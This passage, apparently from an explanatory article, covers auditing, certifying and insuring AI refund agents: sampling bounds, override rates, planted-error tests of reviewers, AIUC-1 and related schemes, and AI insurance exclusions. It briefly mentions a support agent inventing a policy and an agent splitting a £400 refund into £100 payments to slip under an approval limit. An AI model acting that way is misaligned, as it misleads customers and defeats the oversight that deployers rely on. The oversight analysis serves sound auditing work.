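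$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 clean actions, the 95% upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, 1,000 of 100,000 actions would be bad. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the sample can't rule out 1,000. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and two to about 2.1%.

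The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure she sees. If she notices only half, the bound doubles to 2%. If the retailer's staff chose which files to show her, the calculation doesn't apply.

For leaks, the auditor needs an upper bound on the error rate far below 1%. Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions a year and emails a customer's details to the wrong person once in every 10,000, which makes ten leaks a year. A random sample of 300 actions has only a 3% chance of including one. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, the auditor would need to check 30,000 actions and find no leaks. At five minutes per action, that would take 2,500 hours.

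A targeted test takes much less time. Suppose leaks happen only when two customers share a name. This is the case in one action in 500, and the agent confuses the two customers 5% of the time. If the auditor sets up 60 test cases with shared names, she has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. At the same pace, this takes her five hours.

Targeted tests find only the failures that somebody thought to look for, so the auditor also needs to check a random sample of the agent's actions. Some rules don't require sampling, because software can check every action. For example, it could compare the recipient of each email the agent sends with the address on the customer's record. This would leave the auditor more time for questions that need judgement, such as whether a refusal was fair.

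### Override rates and review times

An auditor also needs to know whether human approval works. IMDA recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate). It warns that a low override rate may mean people are approving without checking, and that short review times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

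A low override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If a share $e$ of the agent's proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch a share $c$ of those and mistakenly reject a share $f$ of the good ones, the override rate is

$$o = e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose reviewers reject 1% of proposals and never reject a good one. Two very different refund desks would produce this figure.

| | Wrong proposals | Share of those caught | Override rate | Bad refunds approved per 1,000 proposals |
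|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewers | 1% | 100% | 1% | 0 |
| Poor agent, inattentive reviewers | 5% | 20% | 1% | 40 |

An auditor can check whether a low override rate reflects a good agent or reviewers who miss errors by planting errors, which directly measures $c$, the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers stop 48 of 50, the low override rate probably reflects a good agent. If they stop only 10, they catch about 20%, and dividing the 1% override rate by 20% gives an estimate that 5% of the agent's proposals are wrong. With only 50 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and anything from about 3% to 10% would be plausible. The auditor should also reread a sample of the rejected proposals, because some may have been correct.

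Review times are also ambiguous, since an experienced employee may need only six seconds for a routine return. Comparing her times on easy and hard cases is more revealing. If she also spends six seconds on a £400 refund to a new card, she probably isn't reading the request. Comparisons between reviewers are fair only if the software assigns cases at random, since otherwise one employee may get all the difficult ones.

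Neither measure works well as a target. If the retailer sets a minimum review time, reviewers can simply wait before they click. If it rewards overrides, they will start rejecting valid refunds.

### What the certificates cover

A retailer buying a refund agent is likely to see three kinds of certificate or report. The organisation being examined normally pays for all three.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who carries it out | How often |
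|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system for AI | An accredited certification body | Valid for three years, with annual checks |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and the controls around it | An auditor accredited by AIUC, with technical tests by AIUC | Valid for 12 months, with tests at least every three months |
| SOC 2 | A service company's general controls, such as security | An independent accounting firm | Usually a new report each year |

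An ISO/IEC 42001 certification body first reviews the management system's documents and design, then examines how well the system works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, in 2025 and updates it every quarter. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls, in areas from security and privacy to effects on society. Schellman, one of the accredited auditors, says the process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations and suggests starting with the riskiest agents. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, describes a review of live code, settings and logs, followed by testing with thousands of hostile prompts. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent, has announced that it obtained the certificate.

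Trout and colleagues compare how the standards treat agents that make things up. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention the problem, although it requires organisations to define how they verify their systems. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against source documents, and requires the agent to pass outside tests. A company could therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without any control aimed at the failure in the Cursor case, where a support agent invented a policy.

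A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion and is not a certificate. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over several months. Zeltser notes that SOC 2 doesn't address risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. It is still relevant to the refund desk because it covers ordinary security matters such as how a vendor handles credentials, and the thieves in the Drift case used stolen access tokens.

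A vendor's certificate doesn't cover the retailer's returns policy, its £100 limit or the employees who approve refunds. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

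Trout and colleagues expect that certification will almost never decide an American negligence case by itself, and that courts will refer to NIST's free AI Risk Management Framework more than to ISO/IEC 42001. They think the records a company produces for certification will help its defence more than the certificate will.

### The case for outside auditors

Customers and insurers can't inspect the refund agent, and the retailer has an interest in describing it favourably. An outside auditor can check that description. In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC's Rune Kvist compared this to crash tests, which are run by independent bodies rather than carmakers. The comparison is fair with regard to independence, but a car leaves the factory much like the one tested, whereas each retailer gives its agent different tools and policies. A deployer therefore needs its own checks as well as the vendor's.

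The most serious objection is that auditors work for the companies they audit. Under AIUC-1, the vendor chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. AIUC itself writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. According to Schellman, AIUC's team also does the initial assessment to identify gaps before the audit. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

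AIUC's founders reply that the insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of any claim AIUC would pay itself, so a buyer who relies on it should ask.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that governments license independent verifiers. Trout and colleagues discuss a version in which the government could revoke the licence, which would give verifiers a reason not to be lenient. This wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, since companies would presumably still choose among the licensed verifiers. A retailer can reduce the same conflict in its own audits by having its board, rather than the team that runs the agent, appoint the auditor.

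Critics also object that agents change too quickly for an annual audit to mean much. Quarterly testing only partly solves this. If the vendor changes the model at a random point between two tests, customers will use the untested version for about six weeks on average. It would be better to test whenever the agent changes, so that a new model has to pass before it reaches customers. Trout and colleagues describe a similar problem with standards, which must either be revised as fast as the technology changes or stay so abstract that they give auditors little guidance.

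Another worry is paper compliance, where a company has the right documents but not the controls they describe. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an information security standard. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the whistleblower also accused Delve of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve disputes the claims and, according to Inc., attributes the similarities between reports to standard templates. The allegations are unproven, but IANS warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may be left with the liability.

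The best way to make auditors harder to deceive is to require evidence beyond the audited company's own documents. For example, an auditor who draws her own sample from a payment company's records is much harder to mislead than one who reads a policy the retailer sends her. Certification schemes for AI agents have moved in this direction by requiring tests, though Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society controls.

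### Whether certification reduces incidents

The argument that certification makes agents safer still depends mainly on analogy. Trout and colleagues argue that a credible standard has to reduce harm, but their evidence comes from older fields. They report that American home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 a year in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, after a new standard for devices that cut off dangerous circuits. They also cite an estimate that up-to-date building codes save $11 for every $1 they cost.

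The fire figures are consistent with the standard having worked, but many other things about houses changed over those 23 years. Electrical standards also had an advantage over agent standards, because a faulty wire overheats in much the same way in every house, and the people who wrote the rules had decades to study it.

Comparing certified vendors with uncertified ones wouldn't show whether certification makes agents safer, because careful companies are more likely to seek certification and might have fewer incidents anyway. They might also report more incidents because they keep better logs. A fairer study would certify a randomly chosen half of applicants six months before the rest, then compare how many errors the same outside reviewers found in the actions of each group's agents. Until someone does this, a retailer can treat a certificate as evidence that a vendor has certain controls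 and passed certain tests, but not as a measure of how much safer its agent is.

### What insurance covers

Vendors' contracts often cap their liability, so much of the remaining risk falls on the deployer. The deployer may assume that its existing insurance covers this risk, but often it does so only because the insurer wrote the policy without considering agents and neither included nor excluded them.

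Some insurers are now explicitly excluding AI from policies that previously didn't mention it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard American policy forms and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) explains that they apply to general liability policies and remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury, depending on the form. The exclusions would make little difference to a claim over a wrongly refused refund, which is none of these. The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion, for policies covering directors and professional errors, that removes cover for almost any use of AI.

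CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. These figures don't measure how many customers have lost cover, because insurers can choose whether to use the exclusions. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, and no leading court case had tested the exclusions.

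Cyber insurers seem to be taking a different approach, mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than excluding it, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But most cyber policies expect a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a loss using access the company deliberately gave it. Some insurers may decide that cyber policies don't cover a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed. That could leave the retailer without cover for 3,000 wrong refusals, even if the same policy would pay for an attack on its payment system.

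A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI, including Munich Re, AXA XL and Armilla. Araullo (2026), in *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, reports that Armilla sells through Lloyd's of London with backing from several larger insurers. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its products in June. Specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million, which would be enough for most refund desks, but Trout and colleagues describe the products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow in coverage.

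The wording of an insurance policy can affect the payout more than its limit does. Suppose one fault makes a retailer's AI agent leak 3,000 customers' details. The retailer pays each customer £100 in compensation and must bear the first £5,000 of any loss itself. The insurer pays £295,000 if the leaks count as a single loss under the policy, but nothing if they count as 3,000 separate losses of £100. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies specify what makes AI losses related, because tests based on time and place work poorly for software.

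One proposal is for insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, since a single fault could affect thousands of policyholders at once. This makes sense for insurers, but it would leave policyholders without cover for faults they can't control. The insurer and the policyholder would also have to establish whether the model or the policyholder's own settings caused the loss, which may be impossible without detailed logs.

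Insurers have trouble pricing these risks because they can't see how their customers use agents. Beazley's underwriters now ask about AI governance before offering cover, and Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask for test results and, ideally, override rates. An insurer that gives a discount for a low override rate could reward inattentive reviewers, so it should also ask how often reviewers catch planted errors. Harbor, a start-up described in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) explores how insurers could use an agent's recorded behaviour to estimate losses.

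Ordinary security questionnaires may not help much. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. That figure depends on which incidents she counted, and she has a commercial interest because her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI. Still, a retailer with excellent passwords and backups could have an agent that applies the wrong returns policy.

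Before its next renewal, the retailer could ask its insurer in writing how the policy would apply to a leaked address, a few thousand wrong refusals, and an agent that splits a £400 refund into four payments of £100. It should also check its answers on the application form. In Britain, a business has to present its risks fairly when it buys insurance, and the insurer may reduce or refuse a claim if the business didn't. Before stating that an employee approves every refund over £100, the retailer should test whether the payment system will pay one without approval.
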